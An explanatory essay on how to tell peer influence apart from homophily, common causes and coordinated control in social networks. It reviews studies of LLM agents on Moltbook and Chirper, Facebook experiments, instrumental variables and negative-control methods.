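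Ownership data don't reliably show who controls which agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99 percent of the X accounts linked to agents had exactly one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71 percent of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and one person can open many X accounts. Li found groups of agents with numbered versions of the same name, the largest with 167 variants of "coalition_node". Names are also imperfect evidence of shared control, since the 125 agents named after GPT could easily have had 125 owners.

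### Choosing similar accounts or becoming similar

Chirper.ai, a site resembling X, avoids one of these problems because people can only write a short description of an agent and then watch the platform run it. In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) followed 20,080 English-language agents for a year from May 2023. Every week, GPT-4o-mini rated each agent's posts from 0 (most masculine-coded language) to 100 (most feminine-coded). Agents tended to follow others with similar scores, and the researchers asked whether the agents had chosen similar accounts or become more like the ones they followed.

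Fadaei and colleagues modelled the odds that one agent would start following another, allowing for the tendency to follow back. In weeks 1 to 8, those odds were 17.5 percent lower when the difference between the two agents' scores was one standard deviation larger. From week 17 to week 32, agents slightly preferred accounts unlike themselves. Towards the end, they leaned back towards similar ones.

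For influence, they fitted the equation

$$\Delta X_{it}=\varphi X_{i,t-1}+\gamma\,\bar X_{N(i),t-1}+\alpha_i+\tau_t+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\Delta X_{it}$ is the change in agent i's score since the previous week, $X_{i,t-1}$ is its score that previous week, and $\bar X_{N(i),t-1}$ is the average score that week among the accounts it follows. The coefficient γ measures influence. The agent's fixed effect, $\alpha_i$, absorbs any traits of the agent that stay the same, and $\tau_t$ absorbs whatever affects all agents in a given week. Neither term accounts for traits that change or events that affect only part of the network.

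Fadaei and colleagues therefore added an instrument, a variable that should affect the agent only through the accounts it follows. If i follows j and j follows k, they predict j's score from k's and use only the predicted part in the equation (described in an appendix). They exclude any k that i also follows.

The table gives the estimates of γ in standard deviations, with an asterisk where p is below 0.01. The F statistic measures how well the instrument predicts the scores of the accounts an agent follows, and researchers usually distrust the estimates when it is below about 10.

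| Weeks | γ without the instrument | γ with the instrument | F statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.03* | −0.07 | 809 |
| 9–16 | −0.02* | −0.79 | 6.8 |
| 17–24 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 48 |
| 25–32 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1,395 |
| 33–40 | 0.02* | 0.07* | 6,287 |
| 41–48 | 0.05* | 0.25* | 975 |
| 49–52 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 29 |

With the instrument, influence is statistically significant in two of the seven periods. Fadaei and colleagues conclude that agents first chose similar accounts and later adjusted to them.

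The second half of that conclusion requires k to have no other connection with i, which is doubtful. Chirper offers agents accounts to follow and posts to like, typically from recent activity, so i may see k's posts directly. Homophily also links all three agents, and the fixed effects remove only the part of it that never changes, but the study found that the scores are fluid. The scores also depend on topic. A week of posts about extreme sports scored 20, so a craze for sport in one part of the network would move the scores of i, j and k together. A high F statistic doesn't rule out these problems, because homophily and shared crazes also make k a good predictor of j.

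The size of the estimates is another warning sign. Removing homophily should usually lower the estimate, but the instrument raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 for weeks 41 to 48. This could be because noise in the scores pulls the ordinary estimate towards zero, or because the instrument is flawed. The method in effect divides the association between k and i by the association between k and j. If the association between k and j is 0.2, an association of only 0.05 between k and i that doesn't come from j's influence appears as an influence of 0.25.

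Much of the data is also missing. The 20,080 agents posted in 287,849 agent-weeks, out of about 1.04 million if all had been present all year. Fadaei and colleagues filled each gap with the agent's most recent earlier score or, if there was none, with a later one. Using a later score as "last week's" undermines the time order the equation relies on.

The study gives reasonable evidence that similar agents followed each other early on, and weaker evidence that they influenced each other later. A follow-up could do better than is usually possible with people, because Chirper has each agent's description and could record which model it runs on, which would cover many of the traits that go unobserved in human networks.

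### Does hostility spread between agents?

Most claims of contagion on Moltbook rest on simpler comparisons. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model label posts and comments as hostile or not. Hostile comments made up 13.7 percent of the replies to hostile posts and 3.6 percent of the replies to other posts. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9 percent of later comments were too, compared with 11.1 percent otherwise. They conclude that conflict is contagious among agents.

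They did not hold topic, community or authors fixed, so their design is weaker than the one used for Chirper. Suppose 20 percent of comments on heated topics and 2 percent of comments on calm ones are hostile, whatever the tone of the post. If 65 percent of hostile posts and 9 percent of other posts concern heated topics, then 13.7 percent of comments on hostile posts and 3.6 percent of comments on other posts will be hostile. Those are the observed rates, and this example involves no contagion.

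The same difficulty affects their claim that rewards change agents. In 71 percent of cases, an agent's posts matched its stated personality less well after its most upvoted post. But agents' posts were already drifting away from their personalities over time, and near-identical posts for minting a crypto token made up 57 percent of all posts in the data and 96 percent of those on 9 February. An agent that joined in would have moved away from its personality with or without upvotes. Agents may have copied the minting posts from one another, but their owners may also have wanted the tokens, or a few operators may have run many of the accounts.

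Patterns across the whole site don't identify influence either. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers Moltbook's first eight months, when weekly active agents fell more than tenfold from a peak of about 124,000. New comments on a post taper off much as they do on human platforms, but a few posts stay active for days, which De Marzo and colleagues attribute to self-reinforcing cascades. Those posts could also have lasted because they were better or because the feed kept showing them. Price and colleagues are more careful about a similar pattern, in which the earliest quarter of agents received 884 times as many upvotes on average as the latest quarter. They note that early agents also had more time to collect votes and may have had more skilled owners.

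One common cause of agents' behavior on Moltbook is at least partly documented, because the platform's instruction files are public and the Internet Archive kept copies. On 8 February, Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average number of first-day actions then fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Someone with only the posts and comments might have concluded that newcomers were learning restraint from one another.

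## Which experiments can separate influence, common causes and coordination?

Nobody randomly assigned which posts agents saw on Moltbook or Chirper. A researcher who can randomize exposure to posts can estimate its influence without knowing what makes connected accounts alike.

### What a coin flip does to the graph

Suppose a platform flips a coin for each account j and, on heads, sends its owner a reminder to post about some topic. In the notation of Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, $Z_j$ is the coin, $D_j$ is whether j then posts, and $Y_i$ is whether j's friend i posts later. The path that caused the trouble in observational data becomes

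$$Z_j\rightarrow D_j\leftarrow X_j\rightarrow A_{ij}\leftarrow X_i\rightarrow Y_i.$$

The study still looks only at friends, so the collider at the tie $A_{ij}$ is still open. But the coin and j's traits both affect whether j posts, so $D_j$ is now a collider too, and it blocks the path as long as the analysis doesn't condition on it. It also blocks the path created by a news story that affects both accounts, $Z_j\rightarrow D_j\leftarrow \text{news}\rightarrow Y_i$. The only open path from the coin to i's behaviour runs through what j does. In the trait world, for instance, friends of reminded accounts would include as many enthusiasts as friends of the others, so i would post equally often in both groups.

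The protection holds only if the researcher compares accounts by the result of the coin flip. Dropping the reminded accounts that never posted conditions on $D_j$ and reopens the path. The researcher also has to record the ties before flipping the coin, because reminders can change who follows whom.

Taylor and Eckles describe experiments that randomise who has a tie with whom, whether a peer is encouraged towards some behaviour, or whether the peer's behaviour reaches their friend.

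### Randomising the ties

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, recruited 1,528 people from health websites and randomly assigned them to positions in networks designed in advance. Each person had an anonymous profile and six or eight "health buddies". Participants could not contact their buddies directly or change who they were. The experiment tracked who registered for a health forum open only to participants. Whenever someone registered, their buddies received emails inviting them to register too.

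Random placement prevents people's traits from affecting their ties, so buddies are no more alike than any two participants. Keeping the forum private rules out an outside event as a common cause, because no advertisement or news story could have sent two buddies there on the same day.

In one network of each of the six matched pairs, a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies. In the other, everybody had the same number of ties, but Centola had rewired them at random. Registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks, where it reached 53.77 percent of people on average, compared with 38.26 percent in the random ones. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after one. Those who received a second invitation had usually not acted on the first and were probably less keen than average, so selection should have reduced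 this difference.

The design identifies the effect of a network's shape on how far a behaviour spreads. It is less informative about ordinary friendship, because the buddies were strangers and the study sent every invitation automatically, whereas people usually choose what to tell their friends.

### Nudging the peer

Researchers can seldom make someone's real friends do something, but they can make them a little more likely to do it. In an invented example, a platform takes 100,000 pairs of friends, calls one member of each pair the peer, and reminds half of the peers to post.

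| | Peer reminded | Peer not reminded |
|---|---|---|
| Peers who posted | 30% | 20% |
| Friends who posted | 13.7% | 12.7% |

The reminder raised peers' posting by 10 percentage points and friends' posting by 1 point. If it affects friends only through the peers' posts, those 10 extra posts per hundred peers must account for the one extra post per hundred friends. The effect of a peer's post is therefore

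$$\frac{13.7-12.7}{30-20}=0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points on the friend's chance of posting.

An observational study of the pairs without reminders would give a different answer. Suppose 35 percent of friends posted when the peer had posted and about 7 percent when the peer had not, rates that average to the 12.7 percent in the table. The gap is 28 points, of which 18 come from friends being alike.

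The ratio applies only to the one peer in ten who posts when reminded but not otherwise. Enthusiasts who would post anyway may be more or less persuasive. The calculation also assumes that the reminder never stops anyone from posting, and that it affects the friend only through the peer's post (the exclusion restriction). If reminded peers also phone their friends about the topic, the calculation wrongly attributes the effect of those calls to the posts.

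Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, made that assumption more believable by using a nudge that hardly anyone would notice. For three weeks in 2012, Facebook varied how the posts of 48.9 million users looked in their friends' feeds, for example whether a comment box was already open underneath. The people who posted couldn't see these changes, only the likes and comments they received, which rose by 0.2 to 1.3 percent.

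From these small changes, Eckles and colleagues estimated that receiving 10 percent more feedback led people to write 0.7 percent more posts and to give others 1.1 percent more likes and comments. An ordinary regression on the same users gave estimates 317 to 498 percent larger. For replies on users' own posts, though, the regression's estimates were 36 percent too small for comments and 68 percent too small for likes. The two methods may disagree partly because they average over different people and different amounts of feedback. Even so, these underestimates are another reason not to treat an observational estimate as an upper limit.

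*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known experiment on influence between friends. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message that encouraged voting and included pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,044 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no message.

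Bond and colleagues checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw nothing, and the message without pictures had no effect. For each close friend who saw the message with pictures, a user's chance of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points. Chance alone would usually have produced an estimate between −0.181 and 0.174.

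Dividing the message's effect on close friends by its effect on the users who received it, which Bond and colleagues did not do, gives 0.224 / 0.39, or about 0.57. If the message affected friends only through the user's vote, one extra vote would make each close friend 57 percentage points more likely to vote. Users had about ten close friends, so one extra vote would produce nearly six more, which is hard to believe. The message probably also got people talking, or clicking the button where friends could see it, which violates the exclusion restriction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the message's effects spread between friends than that voting is contagious.

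Even the spread of the effect to friends is less certain than the reported figures make it seem. Taylor and Eckles point out that the test for effects on friends implicitly assumed that the message had no effect on its recipients, which Bond and colleagues had already shown to be false. Tests with this flaw can produce false positives for effects on friends far too often. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting.

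### Choosing what people see

An experiment can also randomize whether a friend learns of a peer's action, without intervening on the peer. The Facebook experiment on shared links did this by randomly leaving some stories out of people's feeds. Researchers can restrict the analysis to peers who acted, because the randomization comes afterwards and does not depend on why they acted.

For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site where readers vote on comments, according to MIT News. A positive manipulation made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent. After a negative manipulation, readers tended to correct the score.

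Without the manipulation, nobody could tell whether a comment was rated well because it was good or because it happened to get early upvotes. The result also suggests that an influence operation could attract genuine votes by casting a few early ones from fake accounts. But the experiment measured the effect of anonymous scores, which may differ from the effect of seeing a friend's opinion.

Experiments on visibility measure influence only through the channel that the researcher controls. They don't work when that channel is always open, as it is for comments on a person's own post, so Eckles and colleagues had to nudge the commenters instead.

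### Neighbours, numbers and consent

Random assignment doesn't stop people in one group from affecting people in another, a problem known as interference. In the voting experiment, 98 percent of users received the message with pictures. People in the group shown no message had 149 friends on average, about 146 of whom would have seen it. The experiment therefore compared people whose friends had nearly all seen the message with people who had one fewer friend who had seen it. Bond and colleagues' estimate of 282,000 extra votes through close friends multiplies that small difference by the number of close friends, which assumes that the tenth friend to see the message has as much effect as the first.

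Coin flips rarely give a reminder to all of a person's friends or to none of them. If each of ten friends has an even chance of a reminder, all ten get one in only 1 case out of 1,024. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, prove more generally that estimating the effect of treating everyone rather than no one can require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of neighbours, if the assignment ignores the network and the outcomes are not modelled. They also construct assignments that use the network's structure and avoid this growth.

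Another remedy is to assign whole clusters of friends to the same condition, which works well for separate schools or villages but less well for a platform. Taylor and Eckles report that even a state-of-the-art division of Facebook into 1,000 clusters leaves over 40 percent of friendships between clusters.

Kang and Imbens (2016), in *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference*, propose varying the chance of encouragement between separate groups. For example, each pupil might have a 20 percent chance of being encouraged in one classroom and an 80 percent chance in another. They warn that the simple ratio from the invented example can lose its meaning when people affect one another. They also require each encouragement to be private, changing only its recipient's behaviour.

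Detecting small effects also requires very large samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 percentage points in turnout, an experiment needs roughly 250,000 people in each of two equal groups. In the invented example, 50,000 pairs per group would give a range of about 6 to 14 points for the effect of a peer's post, while 5,000 would give about −3 to 23. If the reminder prompted only one peer in a hundred to post, rather than one in ten, the platform would need a hundred times as many pairs for the same relative precision. A subtle nudge makes the exclusion restriction plausible but the estimate noisy, so in practice only the largest platforms can use one.

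The company did not separately notify the 48.9 million users or obtain their written consent, on the grounds that this was routine product testing with minimal risk and that Facebook's data policy covered the research. Taylor and Eckles add that an experiment in a network can harm people who were never in it, and that researchers may not know whether participants are children or otherwise vulnerable. Experiments on coordination would raise harder questions, because a comparison group might have to keep seeing a suspected propaganda campaign.

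### What would reveal a director?

All the designs so far measure influence, but finding no influence does not rule out a director. The four worlds with identical records suggest which experiments would detect a director. The table adds two interventions, hiding j's posts and keeping the news from i, to the two considered earlier. It again gives the share of days on which i would post, which is half in every world without intervention.

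| World | Hide j's posts from i | Suspend j | Remove the operator | Keep the news from i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| News | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Operator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Copying | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each of the last three worlds changes under an intervention that leaves the others unchanged, while the trait world changes under none of these interventions. Hiding posts is the easiest of them, and the Facebook link experiment did it on a huge scale, but it only separates copying from the other worlds.

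Hiding j and suspending j have the same effect in the table, but they would differ if j were an operator's lead account. Someone hired to repost whatever j posts will open j's page even if the feed doesn't show j's posts. Hiding j would then change nothing, while suspending j would stop the reposts. An account that behaves this way is finding j's posts outside the feed, but a devoted fan would do the same.

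Removing the operator is the most direct test of coordination and the hardest to carry out. The experimenter must first know who the operator is, which mostly answers the question of whether the accounts are coordinated. A takedown usually removes the suspected accounts as well, so there is no later behaviour to observe. The platform also picks those accounts because of what they did, so comparing them with accounts it left alone would not be an experiment.

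A platform could instead suspend a random half of a suspected network and watch the other half. If the accounts were copying one another, the remaining ones would post less. If they merely shared a trait or were reacting to the same news, the remaining ones would carry on. If an operator controlled them, the result would depend on the operator, who might do nothing, abandon the remaining accounts or open new ones. If accounts that had never seen the suspended ones all stopped posting the same afternoon, common control would be a good explanation, although users who heard about the suspensions might also stop because they feared being suspended too.

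A platform can randomise what its feed displays, though it can't prevent the news events themselves. If accounts keep acting in sync after the feed stops showing them the same stories, the feed wasn't causing it, but they may still have read the news elsewhere.

A more promising test treats violations of Kang and Imbens's privacy requirement as evidence of coordination. Suppose a platform sends only account i a notice about a harmless page that nobody else knows of. Account i posts nothing, yet account j visits the page within the hour. Over many randomly assigned notices, the platform can compare how often j visits when i received the notice and when nobody in the suspected network did. If i and j belong to strangers, the difference should be zero. If one person runs both accounts, that person can read the notice as i and visit the page as j.

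Such a test would identify a hidden channel between accounts, which is closer to coordination than anything public posts can reveal. It would not show what the channel is for, so it would also flag flatmates and members of a fan club with a group chat. An operator who suspected a trap could evade the test by ignoring the notices.

### Copying an agent and replaying its day

If Ian jumps off a bridge after Joey, nobody can observe what Ian would have done if Joey hadn't jumped. Experiments on people get around this by comparing groups. With an AI agent, a researcher can copy the model, its prompt and its memory, show one copy a feed with Joey's post and the other the same feed without it, and compare what they do. If the agent posts in 68 of 100 replays with Joey's post and in 40 of 100 without it, the post raised this agent's chance of posting by about 28 percentage points. The comparison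 requires no assumption about homophily because the two copies have the same traits.

The researcher can also cut the agents' channels of communication at random. Suppose the correlation between agents' posts is 0.50 in a hypothetical simulation with a public feed and a private message channel. Cutting the private channel lowers the correlation to 0.30, hiding the feed lowers it to 0.40, and doing both lowers it to 0.20. The private channel then accounts for 0.20 of the correlation and visible posts for 0.10. The remaining 0.20 must come from something the agents share, such as their model, their prompts or the news.

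That remainder could still include a plan. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, the campaign agents' prompts gave them a common goal, so cutting every channel would not have removed it. A complete experiment would also have to vary the prompts. The two effects also won't always be additive, because a private message may tell an agent to repost something from the feed.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) used replays to measure how likely an agent is to adopt a claim as more peers endorse it. They told the agent that some number of its ten peers, from none to all, had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. They calculated the probability of adoption from the scores the model gave to the two answers, instead of running each case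 many times.

The probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, staying low until enough peers had endorsed the claim and then rising steeply. The table gives the number of endorsing peers at which adoption became more likely than not, for two combinations of model and topic.

| Model and topic | Plausible claim | Borderline claim | Implausible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, commute times | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
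| Mistral-7B, temperatures | 2.1 | 5.2 | 9.9 |

The source of an endorsement also mattered, since Qwen needed three endorsements from experts to accept a plausible temperature but 9.4 from unreliable peers. The agent's assigned personality mattered even more. A credulous agent gave in to a single peer, while a hardened one never did.

Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 such agents on networks and let each respond to its actual neighbours. For claims on the borderline between spreading and dying out, 67 percent of Qwen agents in clustered networks ended up believing the claim, compared with 43 percent in random networks. Centola found an effect in the same direction with people. Once nearly all the agents believed a claim, they kept believing it even after the researchers removed the permanent believers who had started it.

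The experiment cleanly identifies the effect of endorsements, but the instructions produced part of that effect. The standard prompt told the agent, "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". An agent that follows this instruction will show some threshold. The results are better evidence of what moves the threshold than of whether agents have one without that instruction.

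Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied the network instead, setting its homophily at five levels. Their agents debated whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after every part has been replaced, and held opinions on a scale from 0 to 6. At each step, an agent debated a randomly chosen neighbour and then moved one point towards the neighbour's view, one point away, or not at all. Cau and colleagues ran each configuration ten times with two models.

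Opinions converged more easily when homophily was low, because agents met more neighbours who disagreed with them. High homophily could keep the groups apart. The choice of model substantially changed the outcome, as did telling agents what their neighbours thought. Since the researchers chose how alike neighbours would be, they could study the effect of homophily on influence without inferring either from the other. But they generated only one network for each level of homophily, so the ten runs on each network show how much the debates vary, but not how much a result depends on that particular network.

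### Why the laboratory doesn't settle what happened on Moltbook

These experiments make contagion between agents more believable, but they don't show that it caused any particular pattern online. Even if agents respond to hostility in a laboratory, heated topics could still explain the hostile comments on Moltbook.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to live networks either. Banerjee and Moghaddas used two small models, one-word answers and forecasts that the agents could not check. Agents on a live network have longer memories, read posts that a ranking algorithm picked, and may have an owner who steps in. Even within one study, the threshold for a borderline claim was 3.6 peers in one setting and 5.2 in another.

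The experiments also don't show whether the peers are independent. An agent that accepts an implausible claim after ten endorsements will accept it whether they came from ten independent agents or from one operator with ten accounts. The second case involves both contagion and coordination, so an investigator can't distinguish it from the first even with a perfect measurement of how acceptance depends on endorsements.

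Replaying the real event would give much better evidence of influence. If a platform had kept the exact feed, prompt, memory and model version behind an agent's post, it could rerun the agent without the suspected influence and see how often the post still appeared. Chirper runs its own agents, so it could in principle store all of this. Moltbook's agents run on their owners' computers, so any surviving prompts and memories are scattered among thousands of people.

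## When can instruments, natural events or negative controls stand in for an experiment?

Few people outside a platform can flip coins for its users, but weather, laws and accidents sometimes do something similar. Such an event can serve as an instrument, like the random reminder to post in the previous section, if it meets three conditions:

1. It moves the peer's behaviour (relevance).
2. It is as good as random, so it has no connection with the hidden traits or outside events that affect the other person (independence).
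3. It reaches the other person only through the peer's behaviour (the exclusion restriction).

The records can confirm the first condition. Researchers have to argue for the other two, and networks make all three harder to meet.

Relevance matters because the estimate is the change in friends' posting divided by the change in peers' posting. If an instrument raises peers' posting by only 0.1 percentage points, a chance difference of 0.1 points in their friends' posting gives an estimate of 1, as if every peer who posts makes a friend post too.

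Homophily can make an instrument depend on the hidden traits it should be independent of. *Estimating Peer Influence in Multilayer Networks* (2026) considers using the smoking of friends' parents as an instrument to study whether teenagers take up smoking from their friends. Although most teenagers hardly know their friends' parents, friends resemble one another in unrecorded ways, so a friend's home life is related to one's own. The paper instead builds instruments from friendships that cross school grades, which helps only if the hidden traits behind those friendships differ from the ones that matter within a grade.

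A randomly assigned instrument can stop being random once a study selects on ties. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) discusses a proposal to use genes as instruments for friends' body weight. People inherit genes at random but choose friends later. If people of similar weight become friends, a person's own traits and the friend's genes both affect whether the tie forms. The tie is then a collider, so studying only friends creates an association between the friend's genes and the person's own traits.

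Researchers can also use an instrument for the ties themselves. *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data* (2026) uses random initial groups to predict which friendships people later choose. It assumes that group assignment affects people only through those friendships, which is doubtful if group members also share a teacher or a timetable.

### Rain in one city, moods in another

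*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain as an instrument to test whether the mood of people's Facebook posts affects the mood of their friends' posts. Rain can serve this purpose because moods don't cause it, and rain in Seattle doesn't fall on a friend in Dallas.

The researchers studied English-speaking users in the 100 most populous US cities over 1,180 days, from January 2009 to March 2012. They used software to classify posts by whether they contained positive or negative words, then averaged the results for each city and day. They estimated that a rainy day in a city reduced the number of positive posts by people there by 1.19 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.60) and increased the number of negative ones by 1.16 percent (0.78 to 1.55).

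In the second stage, the study predicted the mood of a city's friends from the weather where those friends lived, then checked whether the city's own posts rose and fell with the prediction. The equations controlled for lasting differences between cities and for dates, such as holidays, when everybody is more cheerful. Each additional positive post led friends to write 1.75 more positive posts (1.51 to 1.99), and each additional negative post led them to write 1.29 more negative posts (1.19 to 1.38). By this estimate, a rainy day in New York produces about 1,500 extra negative posts there and about 700 more by friends elsewhere.

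The main objection is that weather systems cover more than one city. If it is raining in New York, it may well be raining in Philadelphia, and rain where a person's friends live would then be a proxy for rain where that person lives. Coviello and colleagues therefore used only days without rain in the city whose posts they were explaining. Separate estimates for rainy days were just as large.

This deals with rain itself but not with its other effects. When it rains in New York, Philadelphia may be dry but grey, and a big storm makes the national news and delays flights. These affect friends without passing through anybody's posts. Coviello and colleagues controlled for how often people wrote about the weather, which barely changed the results. They also found that friends' *future* weather was unrelated to today's posts. That is good evidence against slow-moving similarities between friends,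 but it doesn't rule out influences that reach everyone on the same day, such as news of a storm.

Even small effects of rain on friends' posts by routes other than mood matter, because rain changes moods so little. If news of the storm alone raised friends' negative posts by a quarter of one percent, the estimate would rise by roughly 0.2. The estimates also seem implausibly large. In the model, people respond to the average mood of their friends, so a coefficient of 1.75 means that one cheerful post produces 1.75 more, which produce about 3 more, and so on without limit. This evidently doesn't happen on Facebook. The study is better evidence that moods spread through posts than of how far they spread.

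### Friends of friends

Instruments like weather are rare, and researchers often have only the network data. Manski's reflection problem arises because everyone in a forum responds to the same group average. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009) proved in *Identification of peer effects through social networks* that the problem usually disappears when people have different sets of friends.

Suppose that Ian follows only Joey and Joey follows only Kim. As in the forum example, let β be the effect of a friend's posts, γ the effect of a friend's interest in politics, and η the effect of one's own interest. If Kim's interest rises by one unit, Joey's posts rise by γ + βη, which is γ directly and βη because Kim now posts more. Ian doesn't follow Kim, so Ian's posts change only because Joey's do, and they rise by β(γ + βη). Dividing Ian's change by Joey's gives

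$$\frac{\beta(\gamma+\beta\eta)}{\gamma+\beta\eta}=\beta.$$

Kim's interest is therefore an instrument for Joey's posts. In the forum, nobody could tell strong contagion (β = 0.5, γ = 0) from no contagion (β = 0, γ = 1), with η = 1 in both cases. Here the effects of Kim's interest differ. With strong contagion, one unit of it raises Joey's posts by 0.5 and Ian's by 0.25. With no contagion, it raises Joey's posts by 1 and leaves Ian's unchanged.

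Bramoullé and colleagues show that this works in any network where somebody has a friend of a friend who isn't also a friend, as long as γ + βη is not zero. In a forum where everyone responds to everyone, friends of friends are also friends, so there is no instrument. If the whole network also shares an unrecorded influence, such as good sports clubs at a school, the method still works if at least two people are three or more steps apart. Applying it to the Add Health survey, they found that students took part in more recreational activities when their friends did.

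The method requires Kim's traits to be unrelated to Ian's hidden ones, but homophily makes them related. Ian may have chosen Joey, and Joey may have chosen Kim, because all three enjoy arguing. Kim's interest in arguing would then predict Ian's posts even without contagion. Bramoullé and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give popularity as an example. If popular students befriend one another and join more clubs, and the data don't include popularity, the estimates will be wrong however large the sample is. The instrument that Fadaei and colleagues used for agents on Chirper has the same weakness.

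Better algorithms don't remove the need to assume that the traits of friends of friends are unrelated to the hidden confounders. In *Peer Effect Estimation in the Presence of Simultaneous Feedback and Unobserved Confounders*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the linear equations with neural networks, which lets influence take more complicated forms, but they still make this assumption.

Relevance can fail too. Canen and Chadha (2026), in *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model*, show that peers-of-peers instruments work best at intermediate numbers of ties. Most people have no friends of friends when ties are very few, and friends of friends are nearly the same people as friends when ties are very many. In a network of US legislators who had attended the same schools, the median member had no ties at all. Canen and Chadha also reanalysed a study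 of alliances and enmities in the Second Congo War, using a test that remains valid when instruments are weak, and the confidence intervals became much wider and included zero.

### When both people choose

Often both people have chosen the behaviour being studied, and a researcher wants to know the effect of each choice. Luo, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables*, ask whether one spouse's retirement affects the other's cognitive abilities among retired couples. Health, money and shared plans affect when both spouses retire, so comparing couples directly is unreliable.

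Their solution needs one instrument for each spouse. The wife's instrument identifies the effect of her retirement on her husband, and the husband's instrument identifies the effect of his own retirement on him. The effect of the wife's retirement is the usual ratio of the change in the husbands' outcome to the change in the wives' retirement rate, calculated among couples in which the husbands all made the same retirement choice.

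Selecting couples by the husband's choice would normally bias the estimate, because his choice depends on hidden factors. Luo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each instrument affects only its own person's choice and that, once the hidden factors are fixed, neither spouse's choice affects the other's. They also assume that no hidden factor changes both how strongly people respond to the instrument and how strongly retirement affects the outcome. These assumptions let them estimate the average effect over all couples, whereas the reminder experiment estimated it only for peers whom a reminder could sway.

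The assumption that people choose separately is hard to defend for married couples. A husband may well retire because his wife has just become eligible for a pension. The assumption fails by definition for accounts run by one operator, since a nudge to one account can change what the operator does with all of them.

### Subtracting the bias with negative controls

Researchers can also use negative controls to measure how much bias there is. A negative control outcome is something the peer's behaviour cannot affect, and a negative control exposure is something that cannot affect the outcome. If either shows an association, there is confounding. The test that found "contagious" height among adolescents and the future-weather test in the rain study both used negative controls.

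Most researchers use negative controls only to detect bias. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that a pair of them, a negative control exposure and a negative control outcome, can remove it. In an invented example, Ian and Joey met as adults, and either both are football fans or neither is. Fans post about today's match with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. Half of all fans collected football stickers as children, and so did a fifth of the others. Friends do not influence each other.

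Ian's sticker album is the negative control outcome, because Joey's post today cannot change Ian's childhood. Joey's album is the negative control exposure, because it has no effect on Ian's posts. The table shows how much the probability of each of Ian's outcomes differs between pairs. The first row compares pairs in which Joey's album is the same, and the second compares pairs in which his posting is the same.

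| Difference between pairs | Ian posts today | Ian had an album |
|---|---|---|
| Joey posts, against Joey doesn't | 0.336 | 0.168 |
| Joey had an album, against Joey hadn't | 0.133 | 0.067 |

The 0.168 is entirely bias, since Joey's post can't have affected album ownership. Being a fan has a bigger effect on posting than on owning an album, so the bias in the posting column is larger. The second row reflects only the hidden trait, so the ratio of its two figures shows how much larger. That ratio, 0.133 / 0.067, is 2 apart from rounding, so the bias in posting is 2 × 0.168 = 0.336. Subtracting this from the first figure, which is also 0.336, leaves zero, the correct answer. If Joey's post had raised Ian's probability of posting by 0.10, the first figure would have been 0.436, and the method would have returned 0.10.

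This reverses the logic of an instrument. An instrument must be unrelated to the hidden trait, while negative controls must be related to it. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. If the hidden factors were on record, adjusting for them along with the recorded ones would be enough.
2. The negative controls really are inert. Joey's album must not have affected Ian's posts or Ian's album, for instance.
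3. Some function of the negative control outcome reproduces the effect of the hidden factors on the outcome of interest. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen call it a confounding bridge.
4. The negative control exposure says enough about the negative control outcome to pin that function down.

When the variables are categorical, the last two requirements concern how many values each variable can take. The negative control outcome needs at least as many values as the hidden factor, and the negative control exposure needs at least as many as the negative control outcome. A yes-or-no question about stickers can be enough for a hidden trait with two values, but not for one with fifty.

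Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen applied the method to 10,264 students in Add Health. An ordinary regression with many controls gave an estimated effect of 0.176 points (0.147 to 0.206) on a student's own grades for each one-point rise in friends' average grades (on a scale from 1 to 4). When they used the student's earlier grades as the negative control outcome and the grades of friends of friends as the negative control exposure, the estimate fell to 0.033 (−0.063 to 0.129). With friends' headaches as the negative control exposure instead, it was 0.078 (−0.280 to 0.437).

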